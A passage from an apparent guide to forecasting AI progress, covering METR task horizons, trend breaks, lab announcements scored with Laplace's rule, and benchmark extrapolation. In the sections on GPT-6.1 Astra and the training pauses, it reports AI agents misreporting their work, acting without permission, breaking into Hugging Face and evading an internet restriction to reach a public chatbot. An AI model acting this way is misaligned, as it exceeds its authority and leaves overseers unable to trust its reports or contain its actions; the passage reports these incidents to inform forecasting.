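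Changing the tasks had already shortened METR's estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, for mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised the estimate for GPT-5, which made the trend between them steeper.

The latest measurement, from which a forecast starts, is also uncertain. On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake. The correction cut recent models' task horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less (METR, 2026). If only the starting value falls by 20%, every forecast falls by 20%, whatever the distance. But the latest measurement also affects the estimated growth rate. If someone estimates that rate from the first and last points of a two-year record, cutting the last point by 20% lowers the six-month forecast by 24% and the three-year forecast by 43%.

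The measurements remained imprecise even after one mistake was corrected. METR estimated a task horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the range ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a gap equal to about 11 months of progress at the fastest rate in the table and two years at the slowest. Using only METR's private tasks would have lowered the estimate from 12 hours to just over 7. Since May, METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

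At six months, uncertainty about the starting value matters more than the choice between METR's growth rates, but by three years the growth rate matters more. Better measurements of today's models would therefore help near-term forecasts most, while long-term forecasting requires a better understanding of what drives growth.

### Trends break

The choice between 88.6 and 196.5 days depends on whether the process changed in 2024. If it didn't, the longer record is better because it averages out more noise. Farmer and Lafond found that their forecast errors kept falling as they used more history, up to 16 years. If the process did change, the older models reflect a trend that has ended.

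Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures of AI ability. It fitted several curves to past results and checked how well each predicted results held back from the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of faster progress, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, systems that work through a problem at length before answering. A change like this in the process behind a trend is called a structural break.

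Suppose a trend has a 5% chance of breaking in each half-year. It then has a 95% chance of lasting six months, 90% for a year, 74% for three years (0.95⁶) and 60% for five years (0.95¹⁰). The 5% is only an illustration. Someone who thinks AI progress broke from its trend in 2024 and again in late 2025 has seen two breaks in about 15 half-years, or 13% per half-year. At that rate, a trend has only about a one in four chance of lasting five years.

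A break in the trend also causes a larger error if it comes early in a long forecast. A quantity that doubles every six months grows 1,024-fold in five years. If its growth rate halves after the first year, it grows only 64-fold. If the rate halves six months before the end, it grows about 720-fold.

A break in a trend is hard to recognise while it is happening. In spring 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might be starting to speed up AI progress, but that it was "too early to tell". The main evidence was one new model, whose strength might have come from an unusually large increase in the computing power used to train it, which the company couldn't repeat.

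In November, METR published the results of an investigation at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it was very unsure of that figure, and was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the cause. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) that METR's staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

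Outsiders can't fully check the finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also acknowledged that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Naam reports that the length of real research tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Both findings could be true, since progress may have sped up on neat, checkable tasks but not on messy work. A forecaster therefore has to decide which quantity the trend describes before judging whether the trend has changed.

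### A slowdown people can see coming

Some breaks have causes that forecasters can identify beforehand. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to the task horizon if AI companies could no longer increase their compute so quickly. In their model, a system's ability depends on training compute and on the quality of its algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. A slowdown in compute therefore hurts twice, and the task horizon's growth rate ends up proportional to that of compute:

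future task-horizon growth = future compute growth × (past task-horizon growth ÷ past compute growth).

If compute grows half as fast, so does the task horizon, and its doubling time goes from seven months to 14. Whitfill and colleagues applied this relationship to OpenAI's spending projection, reported in September 2025, in which compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slows. In their forecast, the slowdown delays models that can do a month-long task with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033.

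The delay is longer for more distant milestones. It is about two years for week-long tasks at 50% success, four for month-long tasks, and seven for month-long tasks at 80% success. The slowdown has little effect on milestones that AI reaches before it begins, but more of the progress toward later ones happens at the slower rate. A six-month forecast made in 2025 would have been almost the same with or without the slowdown.

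The evidence for the proportional rule is reasonable but limited. Task horizon and compute both grew steadily from 2018 to 2025, but that alone doesn't show that more compute caused the longer horizons. Whitfill and colleagues therefore also compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms stayed the same. Task horizon rose almost regularly with compute, with some levelling off among the largest models. If that levelling off is real, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

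The forecast's biggest weakness is its assumption that AI can't speed up algorithmic research without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their forecast holds only until such a speed-up begins. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that it may have begun already, in which case their estimate of 2033 is probably too late. Their result is most useful for showing how much a single assumption can change a long-term forecast.

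Forecasting from a cause instead of a trend doesn't remove the uncertainty either, because the cause then has to be forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested forecasts that derive a technology's cost from how much of it the world has produced, but assumed that future production was known. A real forecaster wouldn't know it, just as nobody knows how much OpenAI will spend in 2030.

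### Conditions multiply

Many long-term forecasts need several things to go right, so they can be unlikely even when each step is likely. A model release next quarter may need only a successful safety test and a decision to launch. A forecast for the 2030s may need investors to keep paying, factories to make enough chips, power companies to connect the data centres, researchers to keep finding improvements and governments not to intervene. If each of these five conditions has an 80% chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With 90% each, it is about 59%.

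Multiplying the chances of several steps as if they were independent can give a probability that is much too low. The steps usually depend on each other, since investors who keep paying for AI will also pay for chips and power. Each step's chance should therefore assume that the earlier steps have happened. If the first step has an 80% chance and each of the other four has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the total is 65%, about twice the 33% that comes from multiplying five 80% chances. There may also be more than one route to the same result. Two independent routes with a 33% chance each give a 55% chance that at least one works. Splitting one route into many steps and ignoring the other routes can make an event look far less likely than it is.

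Some forecasts assume a condition, such as no deliberate slowdown of AI. Anyone using such a forecast to plan needs to account for the chance that the condition fails. Suppose an event has a 50% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 20%. The overall chance is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. A slowdown is usually unlikely over the next few months, so the condition makes little difference to a near-term forecast. Over ten years, it could matter more than any other factor.

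### People react

Unlike weather forecasts, AI forecasts can affect what they predict, because companies and governments read them and react. Some of these reactions help a forecast come true. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing for higher scores on METR's chart, while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping the scores rising. It compares the chart to Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling. Companies would surely spend heavily on AI even without METR's chart, because they expect to sell the technology, so the chart's effect is hard to separate from the effect of the technology itself.

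A measure can also become less informative when companies compete on it. If they work hardest on tasks that resemble METR's, the task horizon can stay on trend while models' usefulness for other work falls behind.

Other reactions push against the trend. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down in September 2026, while METR was still investigating how much Anthropic had sped up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Laboratories also paused some work that year. A government frightened by a forecast of rapid progress might restrict AI, or spend more on it for fear that a rival will get there first. Tetlock and colleagues describe the same difficulty with nuclear weapons, where states that think deterrence is fragile may build their own or support efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

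Reactions to AI progress can speed it up or slow it down, which widens the range of outcomes, but most reactions take time. Legislatures need months or years to pass a law, and a company can't build a large data centre in a few weeks. Most of the money and machines that will shape the next six months are therefore already in place. A pause can happen much faster, so even a near-term forecast should allow for one.

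### How far the weather comparison holds

Weather is the usual example of a system that nobody can forecast far ahead. Tetlock and colleagues cite meteorologists' finding that tiny errors in a simulation's starting data disturb the whole simulation within weeks. These errors compound. If an error starts at 1% of the weather's normal variation and doubles every two days, it reaches 100% after about 6.6 doublings, or 13 days, and the forecast is useless. Making the starting data ten times more accurate would add only 3.3 doublings, or about another week.

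The gap between forecasts based on METR's two growth rates also multiplies with time, but halving the uncertainty about a growth rate doubles how far ahead one can forecast before that uncertainty reaches a given size. In a chaotic system, halving the starting error would extend the forecast by only one doubling period, which is two days in the example. If AI progress is more like the technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied than like the weather, careful measurement extends forecasts much further.

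It may be easier to forecast the general level of AI ability in two years than which company will be ahead. A small accident at one laboratory matters less to a forecast of the best model from any laboratory, because a competitor may fill the gap. Similarly, nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

AI progress may be harder to forecast than the weather. Errors in a weather forecast stop growing once the forecast is no better than the seasonal average, but AI progress has no stable average to fall back on. If AI increasingly speeds up AI research, small differences could also compound, as they do in weather, because a small lead today would raise the rate of progress later. METR's results at Anthropic make this more plausible, but one year of faster progress isn't enough to show whether it will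 continue.

### Forecasts that hold up better at a distance

Distance matters less for things that change slowly, which is partly why some experts could still forecast nuclear proliferation 25 years ahead. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of producing milk in the United States typically strayed from its trend by about 2% a year, while the cost of DNA sequencing strayed by a factor of about 2.3. With six years of data, the formula gives a much smaller typical error for milk ten years ahead (about 11%) than for DNA sequencing one year ahead (a factor of about 2.4).

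A distant forecast can also be easier if the question asks whether something will happen by a given date, rather than in a given year. Whitfill and colleagues have two projections for when AI will complete month-long tasks with 50% success, one for 2029 and the other for 2033. A forecast that this will happen in 2029 is right under only one of them, but a forecast that it will happen by the end of 2035 is right under both, even if the forecaster's best guess at the year is off by several years.

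Asking whether an event will happen by a deadline can allow a more confident forecast than asking whether it will happen in a particular year, but this depends on where the deadline falls. Suppose a forecaster's best guess is the middle of 2033, with a standard deviation of three years. She should give the event a 99% chance of happening by the end of 2040 but only about an 11% chance of happening in 2031. If the deadline is the middle of 2033, she should give it a 50% chance, which leaves her as uncertain as she can be about a yes-or-no question.

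The error from simply adding up yearly risks also grows with distance. In Tetlock and colleagues' example, a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war comes to 63% over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), but adding the yearly chances gives 100%. Over five years, adding them gives 5% instead of 4.9%.

Uncertainty about an event's yearly probability also matters more over longer periods. A forecaster who thinks rates of 0.1% and 1.9% a year are equally likely can reasonably give a 1% chance for next year. Over a century, those two rates imply chances of 9.5% and 85%, which average about 47%, well below the 63% implied by a known rate of 1%.

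### How far to pull a forecast towards its baseline

Since distant forecasts contain more noise, a forecaster should rely on them less and on the baseline more. The standard calculation is a weighted average:

adjusted forecast = w × forecast + (1 − w) × baseline, where w = B/(B + N).

B is the variance of the true values around the baseline, and N is the variance of the forecast's own error. If the forecast contains no noise, w is 1 and the forecast needs no adjustment. When N equals B, the forecast and the baseline get equal weight.

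To estimate how N grows, Rethink Priorities used statistical models to predict the results of eight trials of aid programmes, such as cash grants and deworming, 1 to 20 years ahead. It compared predictions of the same result made different numbers of years ahead. The noise grew gradually and roughly linearly. If N starts near zero and grows by a quarter of B each year, the forecast should get a weight of 89% at six months, 80% at one year, 57% at three years and 44% at five. Only the general pattern is likely to carry over to AI, because these were statistical predictions about a very different subject.

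The calculation works for quantities that stay around an average, so that B is the same at every distance. For a quantity that keeps growing, such as the task horizon, uncertainty about the baseline grows too. A rougher but more practical method is to weight the recent trend by its chance of continuing. Suppose the trend implies a 90% chance of reaching some milestone, while past breaks in trends suggest 40%. If the chance of a break is 5% per half-year, the forecast for a milestone six months away is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 88%. The trend has about a 60% chance of lasting five years, so the forecast for a milestone that far away is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40%, or 70%.

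A forecast of the task horizon could combine the recent trend with a baseline, such as the doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019. The forecaster should average the number of doublings each predicts, because averaging the final figures would give the faster rate too much influence. At six months, giving the recent trend a weight of 95% lowers the forecast growth only from 4.2 times to 4.0. At three years, a weight of 74% lowers it from 5,250 times to about 1,500. That is a little too low, because a break in the trend would probably come partway through, after some of the faster growth had already happened. The forecaster should still publish a range along with the 1,500, and METR's table alone gives one from below 50 to above 5,000.

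## Forecasting six months ahead from what AI laboratories have announced

A forecaster looking six months ahead can use more than a trend, because much of what will happen has already begun. AI companies test a model for weeks or months before releasing it, and order chips long before switching them on. Governments usually write a start date into a law. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, came into force in August 2024 and set August 2, 2025 as the start date for its rules on general-purpose models.

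OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI was running training experiments on the model by late July, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026), and named it as an upcoming model on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The hardware was in place earlier. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, at a data centre in Texas.

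However, six months is near the limit of what laboratories have already begun working on. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and its training data runs to June 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), so Anthropic can't have finished collecting the data six months before the release.

Outsiders also see much less than the companies do, so they depend heavily on what the companies choose to announce. In July OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that some staff had been using an unreleased model built for long tasks, and that it had suspended their access after the model failed in ways the company's usual tests had missed. The public learned about the model and its problems on the same day.

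### Three kinds of laboratory statement

AI laboratories announce dated plans for things they control and internal goals that they measure themselves, and their leaders make predictions about the world. These three kinds of statement deserve very different amounts of trust.

Announced plans with dates deserve the most weight. Some depend only on the company's decision, such as Google's plan to double the price of its Gemini 4 Carbon model after November 30, or Anthropic's promise not to retire Fable 5.2 before November 9, 2027. A model release is less certain because the model also has to pass its tests. A stock-market listing also depends on investors. In June 2026, forecasters put a 73% chance on OpenAI going public by January, according to AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that by November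 OpenAI had pushed its listing into 2027.

Competition tempts companies to announce things too early, but it can also bring a release forward. 9to5Mac describes GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, as a "code red" response to Google's Gemini. A company can also meet its date by limiting what it releases. OpenAI built the public version of GPT-6 Astra to refuse advanced cybersecurity tasks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. Some planned releases have no announced date. OpenAI gave paying users GPT-6.2 in November but didn't say when users of its free and Go plans would get it, as ixbt.com reported in *OpenAI переводит ChatGPT на GPT-6.2, но пока не для всех* (2026).

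When a company sets an internal goal, it defines the goal, measures its own progress and benefits from success. It will therefore probably announce that it has met the goal, but the announcement is weaker evidence of what its systems can do. Money can also affect which goals a company chooses. Shah (2025), in *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman*, reported that OpenAI published its best-known research goals in the same week that it finished converting to a public benefit corporation, which opened new ways to raise capital.

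Of the announcements AI laboratories make, their leaders' predictions about the world, such as Anthropic chief Dario Amodei's about how much code AI would write, deserve the least weight, because no company controls the outcome. They are still somewhat useful because the leaders have seen models that nobody else has. But the leaders also need investors, staff and laws that suit them, which can push them to exaggerate progress or play it down.

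Claims about the present need the same caution. *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing on GPT-6 Astra with those words. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Two months after the briefing, the company estimated that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks step by step) completed fewer than half of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

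### From an announcement to a probability

To turn a dated plan into a probability, write down the date and the exact wording on the day of the announcement. Next, find similar announcements whose dates have passed, and count how many the companies kept, missed and cancelled. The starting probability is

(kept + 1)/(total + 2).

Then adjust it for current news.

The formula, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. Three kept promises out of three give 4/5, or 80%, rather than 100%, which three cases could not justify. With no cases, the rule gives 50%. The rule is correct for someone who initially considers every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely.

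Recording the original release date lets a forecaster measure the delay even if the company later changes the date. In June 2025, Sam Altman told people to expect OpenAI's open-weight model (one that anyone can download) "later this summer but not June". In July he postponed it again for safety tests, and it came out on August 5. That was within the summer period Altman had given in June, but later than the June release people had expected.

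The table lists launches that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI planned for particular times in 2025 or 2026. Most of the 2025 dates come from company blogs or from Altman's and Musk's posts on X. "Days" means up to two weeks, "weeks" up to two months and "months" up to six. A launch counts as late if the company missed or moved its date without immediately cancelling the plan.

| Announced | Plan | What happened | Result |
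|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI: GPT-4.5 within "weeks" | Released 15 days later | Kept |
| March 2025 | Google: Gemini to replace Google Assistant on most phones by the end of 2025 | Google moved it into 2026 | Late |
| April 2025 | OpenAI: o3 and o4-mini in "a couple of weeks" | Released 12 days later | Kept |
| April 2025 | OpenAI: GPT-5 in "a few months" | Released August 7 | Kept |
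| April 2025 | xAI: Grok 3.5 the following week | xAI skipped it and released Grok 4 in July | Cancelled |
| May 2025 | Google: general release of Gemini 2.5 Flash in early June | Released June 17 | Late |
| June 2025 | xAI: Grok 4 just after July 4 | Released July 9 | Kept |
| August 2025 | Anthropic: much better models in the "coming weeks" | Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out 55 days later | Kept |
| August 2025 | xAI: Grok 5 by the end of 2025 | Musk moved it into 2026 | Late |
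| October 2025 | OpenAI: erotica for verified adults in ChatGPT in December | OpenAI moved it into 2026 | Late |
| October 2025 | OpenAI: an automated research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI said on September 6 that it had one | Kept, by OpenAI's own measure |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra for paying users in the "coming days" | In general use by September 11, with some features restricted | Kept |
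| By September 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra in October | OpenAI dropped it in late September | Cancelled |

Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) separated the features of the last successful launch that were generally available from those that OpenAI had restricted or only announced.

The table lists well-known cases with outcomes that are easy to check, not a random sample. Delays get more news coverage than punctual releases, so the table probably includes too many delays. The October date for GPT-6.1 Astra may have become public only because OpenAI abandoned it, and a secret plan that succeeded would not appear in the table. Ten of the thirteen plans were due by the end of 2025, before safety problems began interrupting OpenAI's training.

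Without the research intern, which is an internal goal, the companies kept 6 of 12 plans, and the formula gives 7/14, or 50%. The standard deviation is about 13 percentage points because there are so few cases. The estimate also depends on how we read vague words. If "weeks" meant at most one month and "a few months" at most three, Anthropic's promise and GPT-5 would count as late, and the estimate would fall to 5/14, or 36%.

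How far away the planned date is seems to matter most. The companies kept five of the seven plans due within two months, but only one of the four due later. Laplace's rule of succession turns those counts into estimates of 67% and 33%. (GPT-6.1 Astra is in neither group because it's unclear when OpenAI set its date.) The samples are small, and three of the later plans were Musk's or concerned products other than new models. But the pattern makes sense, because a company announcing a launch two weeks ahead has usually finished the model, while one announcing it nine months ahead still has most of the work to do.

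### The automated research intern

In a livestream on October 28, 2025, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, 2025). Altman aimed to run these systems on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Pachocki said the intern should significantly speed up human researchers and the 2028 system should run research projects independently, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. OpenAI does not seem to have named a test or an outside judge for either goal.

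The goal became somewhat clearer in March 2026, when *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an "autonomous" intern that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days. On September 6, OpenAI wrote that it had met the goal "according to our measurements". It now defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is less independence than "autonomous" suggests, though most human interns also work under direction.

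Unlike METR's task horizons, OpenAI's definition doesn't include a success rate, so a system that finished only one in ten of its multi-day tasks could arguably satisfy it.

OpenAI's own figures show that the agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) estimated how often agents succeeded on their own:

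| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both rates at least doubled in seven months, but a month after OpenAI's deadline, its agents still failed to complete about two thirds of the roughly day-long tasks on their own. Results also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. These figures are uncertain. In September OpenAI used an AI system to judge which tasks succeeded and left out the unclear cases. It also warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved, according to ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

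People also still did most of the thinking. OpenAI's safety researchers and those who refine models after initial training said people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers working on initial training said they had developed some solutions jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ideas.

No outside evaluator appears to have confirmed that OpenAI met its goal. Gear Live (2026) advised readers to treat the claim like that of any company "grading its own homework". OpenAI had also reported that by mid-August its research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

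A forecaster in October 2025 should have asked two questions. The first was whether OpenAI would say by the end of September 2026 that it had an automated research intern. OpenAI did say so, and it would have been reasonable to give this a high probability. The second was whether an outside evaluator would find that OpenAI's system could complete, say, half of a fixed set of multi-day research tasks without help. Nobody has published such a test, and OpenAI's announcement isn't enough to tell whether its system could do this.

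The same problem applies to the March 2028 goal, which was still 15 months away in December 2026. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports Altman saying that OpenAI would rather "define what that means" than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. In 2025 Pachocki described a fully autonomous system, but in September 2026 OpenAI described one that works under human supervision. OpenAI may therefore be able to announce success without building what many people had imagined.

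OpenAI has met one internal goal out of one, so the formula gives a 67% chance that it will say it has met the next. That is a very weak starting point, and it is almost no help in predicting whether AI will be doing research independently. The hardest part may be deciding what to work on, since high-level planning was only a tiny share of the agents' output in August. One OpenAI researcher told the company that he or she still had better judgement about which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

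### GPT-6.1 Astra and the missed October date

OpenAI planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. On September 28, it said it had shelved the model because of results in its own safety tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

In the tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting on its work. It had, however, become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off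 between making a model persistent and stopping it from acting without authorisation.

Outsiders had few ways to predict this. OpenAI had tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A reader could reasonably have expected the next version to do about as well as Astra.

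Someone who knew about the October plan in mid-September could have started at 67%, based on the seven plans due within two months. Using only OpenAI's new models would have given 83%, or (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), because the company had met all four of its dates for them. The choice of reference class therefore changes the starting forecast by 16 percentage points.

On September 25, OpenAI reported that five days earlier an agent in training had got around a restriction on internet access and reached a public chatbot. The company then stopped training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it had added more safeguards. The agent wasn't GPT-6.1 Astra, but a company can hardly finish checking an advanced model for release while its evaluations are on hold. Halving the 67% forecast to about 33% would have been sensible and would have lowered the Brier score from 0.45 to 0.11, though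 it's much easier to choose the right adjustment after learning the outcome.

The exact wording of the question also matters. OpenAI released a cheaper model called GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, so "Will OpenAI release GPT-6.1 by the end of October?" could have resolved "yes" even though the model most people had in mind was never released. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after shelving its predecessor, so a forecast of an improved Astra by the end of November would have been right.

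Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro shows the same risk in relying on model names. The United Daily News reported in October 2026 that Google had shelved that model too. Google then released Gemini 4 under new names that replaced Pro and Flash. A forecast that Google would release Gemini 3.5 Pro by the end of November would have failed, even though Google did have a stronger model by then.

### What the training pauses did to the schedule

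OpenAI had already interrupted its training that summer. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. On July 20 the company shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety.

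In June, a forecaster looking for past safety pauses at OpenAI would have found none. Laplace's formula still gives a nonzero probability for an event that has never happened. If the forecaster had counted 12 months without a pause, the formula would have given a 1/14 chance, or about 7%, of one in the next month. That estimate was probably too low after a second interruption in September.

The pauses delayed releases less than one might expect. On August 10, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) discussed a delay to GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI released the model on September 3. That day, Engadget suggested it might be the company's last major model for a while. But OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26. Bloomberg reported in mid-November that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most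 capable systems, after cutting off their internet access, yet GPT-6.2 Astra was ready for release.

A pause in training does little to models that are nearly finished, so a pause in autumn is more likely to delay a release the following spring than a release the following month. Researchers also find other uses for the chips. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra on August 7 because of its possible hacking ability, the computing power used for Astra-type experiments fell by 59% in a week, but experiments on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

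When a company gives no date for its next model, forecasters can use the gaps between its past releases. From August 2025 to November 2026, OpenAI's main releases were GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6, 6 and 6.2, and none of the seven gaps between them was much longer than three months. If each gap under six months counts as a success, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (7 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 89%, that OpenAI will release a model it describes as more capable than GPT-6.2 Astra by May 17, 2027, six months after Astra came out.

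The autumn pause may have delayed the model due in spring, which lowers the probability. But OpenAI would miss the date only if it took about twice as long as its longest recent gap. A forecast of about 90% seems right. A January deadline would deserve a much lower probability, because several past gaps were longer than two months.

### What a release date leaves out

Someone who correctly forecasts a model's release date may still know little about what the model will be able to do. OpenAI presented GPT-6.2 Astra mainly as better and more efficient at professional work. Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI also rated it as its first publicly released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement, one of the risk categories in its safety rules. Nobody could have predicted that rating from the release date or the version number. OpenAI also had not solved the problem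 with honest reporting in the extra seven weeks. It found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work.

The effects of AI developments are even harder to predict from a laboratory's schedule. According to ixbt.com, AI agents now do 5.7 days of work for each OpenAI researcher per working day, up from 0.5. OpenAI's score on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024. So far, an elevenfold increase in agent work has come with a rate of progress only about 17% higher, though the two versions of the index may not be fully comparable and some of the benefits may not have reached released models yet.

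## Forecasting one year ahead by extending measured trends

Companies have not yet announced most of the AI models that will hold the records a year from now, and may not have begun training some of them. A forecaster looking that far ahead usually takes a repeatedly measured quantity, calculates its past growth rate, and assumes that rate will continue. For 2025 and 2026, one-year forecasts of test scores were fairly close, while forecasts of AI companies' revenue were badly off.

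### What a benchmark is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, marked in a fixed way, so that people can compare models released at different times. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each began as a real bug or request that a programmer later dealt with. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the repair, and has to change the code without seeing the tests used to mark its work. Some tests check that the problem is fixed, and others check that the rest of the program still works. The model must pass all of them to solve the problem, and its score is the percentage of problems it solves.

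A single benchmark is useful for forecasting only while scores are in the middle of its range. When every model scores close to 0%, there is no trend to extend, and when they all score close to 100%, scores have little room to rise. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks (37 at the start of 2026). According to the website Globaia, Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is from the models that took several of them, then gives each model a single score. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so a score is informative only when compared with another model's.

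### How to extend a trend

Extending a trend starts with a measure that has several past results, all obtained in much the same way. If the question is about the best model in the world, the trend is fitted only to models that set a record when they came out, because companies also release many small, cheap models that would lower the trend line. Epoch AI fits its current trend to 13 record-setting models released between September 2024 and June 2026.

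The next step is to estimate the growth rate. The index gains a similar number of points each year, so a straight line suits it. Revenue and task horizons tend to multiply by a similar factor each year, so the line should be fitted to their logarithms. The estimate also depends on the period chosen. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the index grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, so a single line through both periods would not match the growth rate of either.

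Percentages need extra care because they can't exceed 100%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in about six months. At one point a month, it would pass 100% about 19 months later. Extending the odds, meaning the number of problems solved for each one failed, works better. The odds rose by 42% over the same six months, from 2.98 to 4.24. Another year of growth at that rate would bring them to about 8.5 and the score to about 90%. This still assumes that every problem can be solved, so the forecaster should check the benchmark for known errors.

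The forecast should start from the newest result. Since February 2024, the typical record-holder on the Epoch index has kept its lead for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The index gains about two points in that time, a small part of a year's growth. An outdated starting value causes a larger error when a quantity grows faster. If a quantity quadruples every year, starting from a four-month-old figure makes the forecast 37% too low.

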